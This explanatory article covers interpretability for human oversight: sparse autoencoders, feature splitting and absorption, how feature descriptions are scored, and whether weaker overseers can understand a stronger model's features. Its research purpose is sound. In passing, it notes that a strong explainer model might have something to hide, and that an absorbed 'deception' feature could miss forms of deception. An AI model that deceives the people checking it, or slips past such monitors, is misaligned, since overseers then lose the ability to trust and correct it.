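# Can a stronger model's general features be explained to less capable human overseers?

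## What it means to explain a feature to someone who knows less

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside an AI model between its input and its output. Developers choose how a model learns, but they do not write down what it learns. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) points out that in almost all cases they do not understand the mechanisms behind the model's abilities. Researchers often respond by looking for features, which are properties of the input or of the model's own state that the model represents internally, and attaching a short description to each one. These descriptions are often intended for an overseer, a person responsible for judging whether the model's behaviour is acceptable. Models now outperform most people at many tasks, so the overseer will often know less about the task than the model does. Whether a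 description is useful to such an overseer depends on what the feature is, what the description leaves out, and whether anyone would notice if it left out too much.

### Activations, neurons and features

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At every layer, it computes a vector (an ordered list of numbers) for each token. These numbers are the model's activations, and researchers usually work with the vector for one token at one layer. A neuron is one unit in a hidden layer, which sits between the input and the output, and it outputs a single number. The neuron "fires" when that number is well away from zero.

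An obvious way to explain a neuron is to collect the texts that make it fire and write down what they have in common. A neuron that fired at every mention of dogs and at nothing else would stand for dogs, but many neurons respond to several seemingly unrelated things. Researchers call such neurons or features polysemantic. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*, an introduction for lay readers, gives the standard example of a neuron in an image model that responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs.

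The leading explanation has been superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by letting them overlap. Two neurons can represent more than two concepts if combinations of their activations count. For example, 0.5 on neuron A and 0 on neuron B might mean "dog", while 1 on A and 0.5 on B might mean "apple". This overlap causes interference, since two concepts present at once can add up to something that looks like a third. The interference is tolerable only if few features are present at a time. Anthropic researchers observed this trade-off in a tiny network that needed 400 features but had only 30 neurons. When the features were common, the network gave each neuron its own feature and did not represent the rest. As the features became rarer, it packed more of them into shared neurons.

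In this view, a feature is a direction among the activations, meaning a particular mixture of neurons. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write its strength on an input $x$ as approximately $\phi^\top h(x)$, where $h(x)$ is the activation and $\phi$ is the feature's direction. This is calculated by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products. They also stress that superposition is still a hypothesis, one possible cause of the polysemanticity that researchers observe. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists three ways polysemanticity can arise without superposition, and Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argued in October 2026 that much of the field had misread the original evidence.

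A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that learns to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Researchers treat each direction as a candidate feature.

### Two kinds of compression

A general feature responds to a wide range of cases through something they share. Astral Codex Ten describes one from a very small language model. It fired on the word "God" in all sorts of texts, and when it fired, the model became more likely to continue with "bless", "forbid", "damn" or "-zilla". The model learned during training to use one feature for scripture, swearing and the name "Godzilla", and an accurate explanation of the feature has to include that grouping.

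The method then compresses again, in two places. First, an SAE keeps a few dictionary entries and drops whatever they fail to reproduce (the size of the dictionary also affects how broad its entries are). The dropped part can be large. Sharkey and colleagues cite a test in which researchers ran GPT-4 on reconstructions from a dictionary of 16 million entries, and its text prediction fell to the level of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. Second, the description replaces the feature's whole record of firing with a phrase. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) describes a pipeline in which a language model sees 40 snippets where the feature fires, each 32 tokens long, and writes a short summary. The summary is therefore based on 1,280 tokens, although the feature may fire many thousands of times.

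When a description covers several concepts, either the model or the description may have merged them, and it is easy to confuse the two cases. If the model merges God and Godzilla, a description that mentions both is correct, and a narrower one would be false. But if the model separates two kinds of contract clause and the description calls both "law", the reader loses a distinction that the model still has.

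Explaining anything means deliberately leaving out some detail. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes one form of abstraction as a model that ignores some distinctions in the underlying system but stays causally consistent with it, so the simpler model correctly predicts what happens when something in the system is changed. By that standard, a description can omit any distinction that doesn't affect what the reader wants to predict or control.

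### Distinct and vague explanations

An explanation is distinct if it lets a reader tell cases where the feature activates from similar cases where it doesn't. A vague explanation fits the cases where the feature activates, but it fits many others equally well.

A feature's description can be broad without being vague. Paulo and colleagues report a description of a feature that fires on "she", "her" and nouns indicating a woman. That covers an enormous amount of text, but a reader can apply it almost without error, and it scored 0.95 on a test of distinguishing text where the feature fires from text where it doesn't. The description of another feature covers proper and common nouns for people, places, ideas or concepts, "with varied applications and contexts". It fits almost any English sentence, and it scored 0.68, where guessing would score about 0.5.

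Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) illustrate the difference with a toy case in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*. Six images show a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and a neuron fires on the first three. Recall is the share of the neuron's firings that a description covers. Precision is the share of images fitting the description that make the neuron fire. Overlap is the number of images that both fit the description and make the neuron fire, divided by the number that do either.

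| Description | Recall | Precision | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

As a description of the neuron, "dog" is too specific and "animal" is too vague. Someone who looks only at the images that make the neuron fire will never find fault with "animal", because they all show animals. Oikarinen and colleagues note that this is perhaps the most common way to check a description, with people seeing the strongest examples and judging whether the words fit.

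### Testing a description

Two better tests are in wide use, and both make the reader predict something.

In a simulation test, a reader gets a description of a feature and must predict how strongly the feature fires on each token. The idea comes from OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, and *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) describes one version. Researchers record the feature's activation on every token of many 64-token fragments and rescale it to whole numbers from 0 to 10. GPT-4 proposes an explanation of when the feature fires. GPT-3.5 then uses this explanation to predict the number for each token in ten other fragments, five on which the feature fires strongly and five picked at random. The score is the correlation between the predicted and the real numbers.

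A detection test requires less of the reader, who gets a description and must say which texts activate the feature. Paulo and colleagues argue that this is most of what matters, because an SAE feature is inactive in more than 99.99% of contexts, and a description fails if it doesn't let the reader tell when the feature is active. *SAEBench* (2025), a standard set of tests for SAEs, uses 14 passages per feature, four that activate it and ten chosen at random. Both tests are still used. In November, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues used detection and simulation to evaluate descriptions of single neurons (*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, 2026).

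The weak point is the choice of passages that don't activate the feature. Suppose a feature activates only on contract clauses that cap what one party can owe the other, which appear in 1 of 1,000 passages, and its description is "law". That description fits 20 of the passages, including the one that activates the feature. A reader who relies on it correctly accepts that one, wrongly accepts 19 others, and correctly rejects the remaining 980, or 98.1% of the 999 that don't activate the feature. Balanced accuracy, the average of the two success rates, is (100% + 98.1%) / 2, or about 99%. Yet only 1 of the 20 passages the reader accepts activates the feature.

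A small test would probably not reveal this. If it uses ten random silent passages, there is about an 83% chance that none concerns law, and then the description "law" gets a perfect score. If the silent passages were instead the 19 other legal ones, a reader using the same description would accept all of them, and balanced accuracy would drop to 50%, the same as tossing a coin.

Oikarinen and colleagues tested how often scoring methods miss overly generic descriptions. They took correct descriptions, doubled the number of cases each one fitted by adding random wrong ones, and checked whether the score fell noticeably. Balanced accuracy did so for only 54% of the neurons. Correlation did so for 99.9%, but for only 60% when half the sample consisted of the strongest firings. Researchers usually sample this way in simulation tests to save money. The failures were concentrated on rare features,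 which is a problem for SAEs because they push features to be rare. In the theoretical analysis, nearly every metric could detect an overly generic description once a neuron fired on more than a tenth of inputs.

The arithmetic of the "law" case also applies in practice. In *AtomEx* (2026), a points-based scorecard imitates an image classifier's decisions about classes such as beagle and school bus. Like a verbal description, a scorecard can match too many inputs. Even against similar images (other dog breeds, other road vehicles), its balanced accuracy was 96.1% for beagles and 92.8% for school buses. But if each class appeared once in 1,000 images, its overall error rates would imply a precision of 9% for beagles and at most 19% for school buses. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested verbal descriptions of the 0.6% of neurons in a small language model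 that GPT-4 itself rated as well explained, and found a precision of 0.64 and a recall of 0.50.

### What the reader knows and needs

The "reader" in these tests is usually another language model, and the score depends partly on which model it is. Paulo and colleagues found that a smaller model scores lower as the reader, even on simple tests such as detection. On the same set of descriptions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached higher simulation scores on average than Llama 70B. They also asked people to rate how well 81 descriptions matched the texts in front of them. These ratings agreed fairly well with the detection and simulation scores, with a rank correlation of about 0.6. But the people were not asked to predict anything, so the result doesn't show how well a person would do in the model's place.

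An explanation helps people tell cases apart only if they can apply its terms. A contract lawyer could use the description "passages that depend on promissory estoppel" to pick out the right passages. Someone who has never met the term would learn only that the passages have to do with law, which a vague description would also have told them. The description would get full marks in a detection test with a well-read language model as the reader, whether or not a human overseer could understand it.

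A good explanation depends on what the overseer wants to do with it as much as on what they know. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or to achieve other practical goals with it. The label "law" is good enough for deciding which of a million features deserve a closer look in an audit of legal advice, but it is nearly useless for predicting whether the feature will fire on the next contract. Even a perfect account of when a feature fires may not help someone who wants to change what the model writes. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) show a neuron that pushes the model towards the word "John" both in a question about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and in an unrelated one about who wrote the last of the four Gospels. The neuron's automated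 description covers only when it activates and doesn't mention "John".

### Three ways of being less capable

An overseer may lack the concept that a feature represents. In its original work on neurons, OpenAI suggested that some might stand for single concepts that people do not understand or have no words for. Barez and colleagues allow for this in their definition of a concept, which need only be a reusable unit of information and "need not admit a natural human description". Sharkey and colleagues mention a mild precedent, a small model that learned to do modular addition (clock arithmetic) using Fourier transforms, where a person would just carry digits. Researchers understood this only in retrospect, even though they already knew about Fourier transforms. A stronger model might use a concept for which nobody has the mathematics.

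An overseer may also understand every description but be unable to hold enough of them in mind at once. Astral Codex Ten predicts that the answer to questions such as whether a model uses racial stereotypes will lie in some combination of millions of features and connections. Growth in model size probably makes this worse. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models must keep on each token for their predictions to stay almost unchanged. From the smallest to the largest model in Google's Gemma 3 family, the number of neurons that must be kept rises about twentyfold, even though their share of all neurons falls from 37.9% to 21.5%.

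The third handicap is being unable to check the explanation, since a wrong description can look right. Sharkey and colleagues report that strongly activating examples often yield plausible explanations even for arbitrarily chosen directions, and that people shown examples from different datasets found dramatically different meanings in the same direction of one language model. On Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of features, one feature of the model Qwen3-32B has two automated descriptions, one about technology product and industry news and the other about headings and section titles. Perhaps it fires on technology headlines and both are half right. A detection test with well-chosen passages can settle this, but someone who can't run one has to take one of the descriptions on trust. That trust is harder to justify when the explainer is itself a strong model, since, as Astral Codex Ten points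 out, it might be the one with something to hide.

Researchers disagree about whether less capable human overseers can understand a stronger model's general features. Some think the features are readable as they stand. This is roughly the view of Cammarata, who holds that researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. Others think the features can be described only approximately, well enough to start an investigation but not to conclude one. A third group thinks strong models represent some things that human vocabulary has no words for, and that people will have to learn new concepts before any description of these things can be distinct.

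## Sparse autoencoders and the choice between broad and narrow features

The number of entries chosen for an SAE's dictionary largely determines how broad its features are. A small dictionary may have one entry for mathematical text, while a large one may have separate entries for algebra and geometry but none for mathematics as a whole. Both can come from the same activations of the same model, so what an overseer concludes from the feature descriptions may depend on the size of the dictionary. The usual training method also tends to leave general features with gaps that their descriptions don't mention.

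### How an SAE rewrites an activation

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) set out a version of the SAE method that much later work builds on. They trained SAEs with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 entries on 8 billion activations from a small language model with a single layer of 512 neurons.

An SAE has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder takes an activation $x$ and works out how strongly each entry in the dictionary should fire:

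$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(w_i \cdot (x - b_d) + b_i\right)$$

Here $f_i(x)$ is the strength of entry $i$. The vector $b_d$ is a fixed offset that the SAE subtracts from every activation. The vector $w_i$ holds the entry's weights, and the dot is the same multiply-and-add operation as in $\phi^\top h(x)$ earlier. The number $b_i$ makes the entry easier or harder to turn on. ReLU changes negative results to zero, which leaves most entries switched off. The decoder then adds up the active entries to get a reconstruction, $\hat{x}$:

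$$\hat{x} = b_d + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

The vector $d_i$ is the entry's direction, which it adds to the reconstruction when it fires. A separate set of numbers, $w_i$, determines when the entry fires, and it doesn't have to match $d_i$.

Training adjusts all these numbers to make the following loss as small as possible on average:

$$L(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i |f_i(x)|$$

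The first term, the reconstruction error, is the sum of the squared differences between the activation and its reconstruction at every position. The second term, the sparsity penalty, is $\lambda$ times the sum of the strengths of all the entries, where $\lambda$ is a number that the designer picks. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) explains that a higher $\lambda$ switches more entries off but loses more information, while a lower $\lambda$ improves reconstruction but makes features harder to interpret. Many newer SAEs drop the penalty and keep only the $k$ strongest entries for each token (TopK), or an average of $k$ per token across a large batch (BatchTopK).

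An SAE needs some pressure towards sparsity. Its dictionary has more entries than the activation has numbers, so without that pressure it could learn more or less to copy its input, as Christopher Potts points out in *Methodological disaster zone*, his 2026 notes on his own satirical song about interpretability. But researchers want features that people can understand, and sparsity is only a stand-in for that. Researchers can't ask a person for a rating at every step of training, so they train the SAE to minimise something that a computer can measure.

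### One broad feature becomes several narrow ones

Feature splitting occurs when a broad entry in a small dictionary becomes several narrower entries in a larger one. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) collects examples from earlier work. Bricken and colleagues found an entry for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. In a larger dictionary, it split into three entries, one for the letters in such text, one for the digits, and one for stretches that encode ordinary characters. Entries for mathematical text in general also split into entries for particular kinds of mathematics.

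Splitting often does no harm. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found one entry for words beginning with a capital L and another for words beginning with a lowercase l. Both entries are easy to recognise. The researchers note that either a single entry or a pair could be more useful, depending on the context. Splitting can even make descriptions more distinct, since "question marks" rules out more text than "punctuation" does.

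But the broad entry may disappear. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) describes a dictionary with entries for commas, full stops and question marks but none for punctuation. The language model might still use the broad category, and the SAE still reproduces it, because the directions for all three marks contain a shared punctuation component. But this component has no entry of its own, so it gets no description. Someone searching the dictionary to learn whether the model treats punctuation marks alike would find no relevant entry.

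### How a general feature gets holes

Feature absorption is harder to spot because the broad feature remains and looks sound, but does not activate in some cases that its description covers. Chanin and colleagues named the phenomenon and proved that the sparsity penalty encourages it whenever one feature implies another.

The main example involves the word "short", which starts with S. Suppose the model represents "starts with S" as a direction $s$ and "is the word *short*" as a direction $t$. Both have length 1 and they are at right angles, so $s \cdot s = t \cdot t = 1$ and $s \cdot t = 0$. Without the offsets, the activation for "sun" is $s$ and the activation for "short" is $s + t$.

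The natural solution has one entry that detects and adds $s$ and a second that detects and adds $t$. Both fire with strength 1 on "short". The reconstruction is perfect, and the strengths add up to 2.

Now let the "short" entry take over a share $\delta$ of the other direction, where $\delta$ is between 0 and 1. Its own direction becomes $t + \delta s$. To avoid counting $s$ twice, the "starts with S" entry has to fire less on "short", so its encoder weights become $s - \delta t$. On "sun", nothing changes, because $(s - \delta t) \cdot s = 1$. On "short", the strength of the "starts with S" entry is

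$$(s - \delta t) \cdot (s + t) = 1 - \delta$$

and the reconstruction is $(1 - \delta)s + (t + \delta s) = s + t$, which is still perfect. The strengths now add up to $2 - \delta$.

| Share taken over ($\delta$) | Strength of "starts with S" on "short" | Strength of "short" | Sum | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | $s + t$ |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | $s + t$ |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | $s + t$ |

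If "short" makes up a fraction $p$ of the text, full absorption lowers the average penalty by $\lambda p$ and costs nothing in accuracy. Training therefore pushes $\delta$ towards 1, where the "starts with S" entry fires on every S-word except "short". (Some SAEs force every direction to have length 1. The "short" entry would then need a strength of about 1.41, which is still less than 2.)

Chanin and colleagues checked this in a toy setting with four made-up features and an SAE with four entries. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four perfectly. When one feature occurred only with another, the entry for the broader one developed this hole. In messier settings, absorption was partial. For example, if the narrow feature sometimes occurred without the broad one, the broad entry still fired when both were present, but more weakly than it should have.

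They also found the "short" case in a real model, Google's Gemma 2 2B. One entry looked like a good detector of words starting with S, but it didn't fire on "short". A second entry, for variants of the word "short", fired instead. Its direction contained only about a fifth as much of "starts with S" as the main entry's, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount of it. Switching off the second entry affected the model's tendency to name the right first letter far more than switching off any other entry. Once the researchers had removed the "starts with S" part from its direction, switching it off no longer had a significant effect, so the information about the letter had moved into the entry for the word.

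Absorption appeared in all of the several hundred language-model SAEs they tested and was more common in larger and sparser dictionaries. *SAEBench* describes the typical outcome as an entry that fires on 95% of words starting with S and misses an arbitrary 5%.

The description "words starting with S" is specific but slightly false, because the entry doesn't fire on "short", and the usual tests are unlikely to show this. The examples on which the entry fires all fit the description. A passage that contains "short" will often contain another S-word on which the entry does fire, so a detection test that uses whole passages will rarely expose the gap. Missing one word hardly matters in a spelling task, but it would matter if an overseer relied on an entry described as "deception" that missed a common form of deception because that form had its own entry. Chanin and colleagues take absorption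 as a sign that SAE entries may be inherently unreliable detectors. They consider this particularly important where people need to be confident that an entry fully tracks a behaviour such as bias or deception.

### Three experts compare features

People can sometimes find such gaps by reading two features side by side. In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) built a visual tool for checking machine-written descriptions and tried it with three interpretability experts. The experts worked on a 16,384-entry dictionary for one layer of Gemma 2 9B. For each entry, the tool held 20 text examples, three descriptions by different language models, and three automatic scores for each description.

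Each expert went through three stages in about two hours. They first compared pairs of similar entries to see whether the two entries split one concept arbitrarily. They then judged whether the descriptions of entries matched the examples. When a description didn't match, they decided whether the language model had missed a pattern or the entry had no clear pattern. There were 16,384 entries, too many to read in that time, so the experts assigned between 138 and 168 labels each and a classifier extended their judgements to the rest.

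One pair showed the same kind of fault as "short". The first entry fired on words beginning with "sta", such as "station", "static" and "Stanford", and seemed to miss only "state". The second fired only on "state". Each entry had a faithful description, and the expert saw the fault only by reading the two sets of examples together.

Such pairs seemed to be rare, affecting only 18 to 57 entries depending on the expert, or at most 0.35% of the dictionary. This is probably an underestimate. One of the researchers, with help from Claude Opus 4.8, later relabelled 233 of the entries with more time, and each expert's results included only 23% to 44% of the arbitrary splits in that set. The tool also set aside any pair whose directions had a similarity below 0.40. An absorbing entry may contain only a little of the broad direction, as the one for "short" did, so some such pairs may never have reached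 the experts.

A far more common problem was entries with no coherent pattern, which no choice of words could explain. After the classifier had extended each expert's labels, such entries made up 43% to 46% of the dictionary. A baseline that used only automatic scores classified 58% of the incoherent entries in the 233 as well explained, while the experts' results correctly identified 67% to 87% of them. The exact shares are uncertain because the classifier's labels agreed poorly with the later labels, but all three experts found that this was the main failure.

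The study also suggests that machine-written descriptions can mislead experts. One expert usually read the phrases that the language models agreed on before reading the examples. For one entry, the phrase was "missing". The expert looked for that idea, found few matches and marked the descriptions as inadequate. On a closer look, the expert saw that the examples expressed it in other ways, such as "citation omitted", and reversed the decision. The same thing happened with two more entries. The other two experts always formed their own idea first and had no such reversals. Three labels from one specialist are weak evidence, but an overseer who knows less about the subject would probably find it even harder to set a suggested reading aside.

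### How many descriptions must a reader know?

If broad and narrow dictionaries both have faults, one way to choose between them is to pick the one that gives the shortest explanation. An explanation's description length is the number of bits needed to send it to someone, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question.

Suppose a dictionary has 1,000 entries and 10 of them are active on a token. There are about $2.6 \times 10^{23}$ ways to choose those 10, so identifying them takes $\log_2 \binom{1000}{10}$, or about 78 bits. With a dictionary of 1,000,000 entries, perhaps only 3 need to be active, and identifying them takes about 57 bits. The larger dictionary gives a shorter message, but the reader must already know what the million entries mean. At ten words per description, reading a thousand descriptions takes about 40 minutes, while reading a million takes about 670 hours.

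Whether the million entries are worth learning depends on how much the reader will use them. If each description takes about 100 bits, the extra 999,000 add about 100 million bits. The larger dictionary saves 21 bits per token, so it reduces the total only after about 5 million tokens. A language model that monitors another model could read that many quickly, but a person checking a few conversations never would.

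Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, propose choosing dictionaries this way. First decide how much reconstruction error is acceptable, then train several SAEs that meet the limit and pick the one with the shortest description length. They estimate that length for one token as at most

$$k\,(B + \log_2 D)$$

where $k$ is the number of active entries, $D$ is the size of the dictionary and $B$ is the number of bits needed to give one entry's strength. For an existing SAE on GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, $k$ is 65, $D$ is 25,000 and $B$ is 7, which gives 1,405 bits. Sending the model's 768 numbers directly at the same precision would take 5,376 bits. At the other extreme, a dictionary could have an entry for every possible text of 128 tokens, with one active at a time. The published figure for this is 13,993 bits, which multiplies the cost of naming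 the entry by seven. The formula itself gives about 2,006, so the existing SAE still wins. The comparison flatters it a little, since it reproduces only 93% of the variation in the activations and the other two methods lose nothing.

One experiment with the method compared SAEs that had the same reconstruction error on images of handwritten digits. The sparsest SAEs learned entries that looked like whole digits from the data, and the least sparse learned small fragments. The shortest description came from an SAE in between, whose entries looked like pen strokes that several digits share. These features are broad in a useful way, because a reader can learn a few and recognise them in many digits.

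Description length also gives a rule for when to merge or split features. Suppose "red" and "triangle" each apply to 10% of images. An SAE could have one entry for each, or it could add a third for red triangles and keep the first two for images with only one of the properties. The second option has fewer active entries, so a sparsity penalty always favours it. Description length favours it only if the two properties often occur together. If they are unrelated, the two-entry version takes 0.938 bits per image on average and the three-entry version takes 0.954. If 9% of all images are red triangles, the two-entry version still takes 0.938 bits, but the three-entry version takes 0.598.

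It helps less with absorption. Ayonrinde and colleagues discuss the pair "animal" and "bird", where every bird is an animal. Suppose 10% of inputs mention an animal and a tenth of those mention a bird.

| Entries | Average bits per input |
|---|---|
| "animal" and "bird", sent separately | 0.550 |
| "bird" and "animal other than a bird" | 0.517 |
| "animal", then "bird" only if there is an animal | 0.516 |

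The second row shows absorption, which is shorter than the ordinary pair in the first row. The third row keeps "animal" whole and is always the shortest, as Ayonrinde and colleagues show, but here only by about a thousandth of a bit. It also needs an SAE that stores entries in a hierarchy. People can understand it, which is a better reason to prefer it than its length.

They argue separately that a reader must be able to understand each entry without knowing what the others are doing, because there are far too many combinations to keep in mind. A reader of the million-entry dictionary could look up just the three active entries instead of memorising them all, but only if each description holds on its own. Absorption breaks that condition, since nobody can fully understand the "starts with S" entry without knowing about the one for "short".

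Ayonrinde and colleagues treat the dictionary as a fixed term in the description length and say that it becomes negligible as the data grow. *On the Sparsity-Storage-Accuracy Tradeoff in Parsimoniously Activated Dictionary Learning* (2026) instead uses a loss with a reconstruction term, a sparsity term and a penalty for each dictionary entry that the data use. The penalty equals the greatest strength at which the entry fires. This is closer to the position of a human reader, who has to learn every new concept, although the penalty depends on how strongly an entry fires, not on how hard it is to learn.

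### Several levels in one dictionary

Bussmann and colleagues try to avoid the choice. Their Matryoshka SAE, named after the Russian nesting dolls, contains several dictionaries inside one another. In their main experiment, on Gemma 2 2B, the full dictionary has 65,536 entries. The first 2,048 entries must also reconstruct the activation by themselves, as must the first 6,144, the first 14,336 and the first 30,720. The loss adds up the errors at all five sizes:

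$$L(x) = \sum_{m} \lVert x - \hat{x}_m \rVert_2^2$$

where $\hat{x}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ entries only. (A small extra term, which many SAEs use, is left out here.) The early entries have to cope without the later ones, so they tend to become broad.

The algebra of absorption shows why this helps. Suppose "starts with S" is among the early entries and "short" comes later. On the word "short", the activation is $s + t$, and the early entries alone reconstruct $(1 - \delta)s$. The squared error of that early reconstruction is $1 + \delta^2$, so any absorption now increases it. With the same sparsity penalty as before, applied once, absorption adds $p\delta^2$ to the error and reduces the penalty by $\lambda p \delta$. The best value of $\delta$ therefore falls from 1 to $\lambda / 2$, which is small when $\lambda$ is small, but not zero.

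For a model trained on children's stories, a dictionary of 300 entries had one entry that fired on "she", "her", "girl" and names such as "Lily" and "Sue". With 1,000 entries, "Lily" had its own entry and the general one stopped firing on it, so the dictionary no longer showed that the model treats Lily as a female name. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 entries had entries for Lily and Sue and also kept a general entry that fired on female names without exception.

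Bussmann and colleagues measured absorption on Gemma 2 2B using first letters, as Chanin and colleagues had done. The absorption rate was 0.05 for the Matryoshka SAE and 0.49 for a standard BatchTopK SAE, both with an average of 40 active entries per token. The standard SAE used an average of three entries to represent each first letter, while the Matryoshka SAE used one. The Matryoshka SAE took about 50% longer to train.

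Yet when GPT-4o-mini described 1,000 entries from each SAE and predicted when they would fire, the two sets of descriptions scored about equally well. Few of those entries can have been about first letters, so this is not a direct contradiction. But it fits what the experts found with "sta" and "state", that scoring descriptions one at a time does little to reveal gaps between them.

Bussmann and colleagues argue that splitting and absorption come from a short-sighted training objective and are not basic limits of SAEs. In their tests, larger Matryoshka dictionaries matched or beat smaller ones on almost every measure, while other designs often got worse as they grew. They also argue that it is useful to have several levels of detail at once. An overseer could use the entry for female names to see how the model classifies Lily, and the entry for Lily to follow a particular character. With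 both available, nobody has to choose a level in advance, which seems a good answer to the problem of missing broad features. It is still unclear whether this helps human readers, because the evaluation relied on automatic measures. Bussmann and colleagues list tests with people as future work.

### No single correct set of features

Researchers had hoped that a large enough SAE would find a model's true features. Leask and colleagues call a set of features canonical if it is unique, complete and made of parts that don't break down further. They tested two of these conditions with SAEs on GPT-2 and Gemma 2 2B.

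Completeness was tested by adding entries from a larger SAE to a smaller one. If an entry improves the reconstruction, it carries information that the smaller SAE lacked. If it makes the reconstruction worse, the smaller SAE already had that information, which is now counted twice. There were many entries of both kinds. In an SAE with 1,536 entries, 657 had no close match in an SAE with 768, including one that fired on the phrase "make sure".

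To see whether entries break down further, they trained a second SAE on the directions of the first. It described each of the 49,152 directions as a mixture of about four out of 2,304 more basic ones. The mixture for the Albert Einstein entry included scientists, famous people, German and words starting with a capital E. The one for rugby included sport, Ireland and words starting with R. Given descriptions of an entry's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the matching entry out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. But the parts accounted for only 55% of the variation among the directions, so they miss a good deal of what makes the Einstein entry specific.

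A larger dictionary may therefore mix new concepts with finer versions and combinations of old ones. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) infers from this overlap that some superposition remains inside the dictionary, although dictionaries are built to remove it.

Potts notes that an SAE's features would also not be uniquely determined, even with perfect reconstruction and a fixed level of sparsity. The usual penalty depends only on total strength, so it can be the same whether a concept is in one entry or spread over several. Barez and colleagues list instability across random seeds, the arbitrary starting points of training, among the known failures of SAEs.

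Leask and colleagues conclude that researchers should try dictionaries of several sizes and choose the one that suits the task. This is sensible advice for researchers who can measure success at the task, but it is harder to follow for an overseer who doesn't yet know what is wrong with a model and so can't tell which level of detail will reveal it. Audits of models with hidden problems are the best test of how much this difficulty matters.

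### What the dictionary leaves out

Descriptions of SAE entries cover only what the SAE reconstructs, so whatever it fails to reconstruct has no description at any level of detail. In the 2025 comparison on Gemma 2 2B, with 65,536 entries and about 40 active per token, the standard SAE failed to reproduce 28% of the variance in the activations, and the Matryoshka SAE 30%.

Larger dictionaries reduce reconstruction error, but slowly. In the series that Leask and colleagues trained on GPT-2, the error fell from 2.72 with 768 entries to 1.21 with 49,152, while the number of active entries stayed at around 40. So a dictionary 64 times as large still had 44% of the smallest one's error. The first doubling removed 18% of the error and the last removed 9%.

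The effect on the model's output can look much smaller. When Leask and colleagues ran GPT-2 on reconstructions from the largest of these dictionaries, it kept 97.8% of the improvement in prediction that the original activations provide over activations set to zero. But setting activations to zero does enormous damage, so even a serious loss can look small on this scale. Sharkey and colleagues cite a test that gives a better idea of what a few per cent can mean, in which GPT-4 running on reconstructions performed only as well as a model trained with a tenth of the compute.

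An SAE's reconstruction error comes partly from particular concepts that the SAE has no entry for. For example, the larger dictionary had a "make sure" entry and the smaller one did not. On text where that entry didn't fire, the smaller dictionary's average error was 2.70. On text where it did, the error rose to 3.29. The larger dictionary's error rose too, but by only half as much. Leask and colleagues saw a similar pattern on average across all 657 entries without a match. A reader who sees only the list of active entries can't tell that one is missing. Neurons don't have this problem, because their outputs are the model's own numbers and need no reconstruction, which is part of the case for going back to them.

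## Single neurons and the claim that networks are already readable

Researchers turned to SAEs largely because their attempts to read neurons directly had gone badly. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues rated the neurons of their one-layer model on a scale that went up to 14. The median neuron got 0, which meant that the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. Bills and colleagues at OpenAI, who introduced the simulation test that year, counted about 1.7% of neurons as interpretable by their most generous measure. Cammarata, who started the OpenAI project and now works at the company Goodfire, cites both figures but blames the early failures on old network designs and weak tools. He thinks that people can now read most neurons directly.

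Neurons need no reconstruction. Researchers also don't have to choose between broad and narrow features, because training has already set how broad each neuron is. But Cammarata's main figure is the share of cases in which a neuron has "one main job", whether that job is as narrow as detecting mentions of the Titanic or as broad as detecting law.

### What cats and cars have in common

*Zoom In* (2020) made neuron 4e:55 in InceptionV1, an image model from 2014, famous for responding to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata, a co-author of the paper, has now withdrawn that interpretation. According to *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, an article on the Chinese technology news site 雷峰网, the neuron detects V shapes. It fires for the pointed face of a fox, a jet of flame, the nose of a car and a V of water from a fireboat. Round faces, balls and wheels push its output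 below zero.

The old mistake came partly from the pictures researchers relied on. A program made these pictures by adjusting an image until the neuron fired as strongly as possible. The training images included many cats and dogs, so the program tended to add whiskers and fur whether or not they were needed to activate the neuron. Cammarata's team made the program activate the neuron more the way real images do. They also looked at what lowers the neuron's output, which gave them a second way to check their interpretation.

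"V shapes" is a broader and more distinct description than "cat faces and car fronts". It covers the foxes and the flames, and a reader using it would not expect a round-faced cat to activate the neuron. Readers also need no special knowledge to apply it. But most photographs contain a V somewhere, so the description still needs testing on images that contain V shapes but do not activate the neuron.

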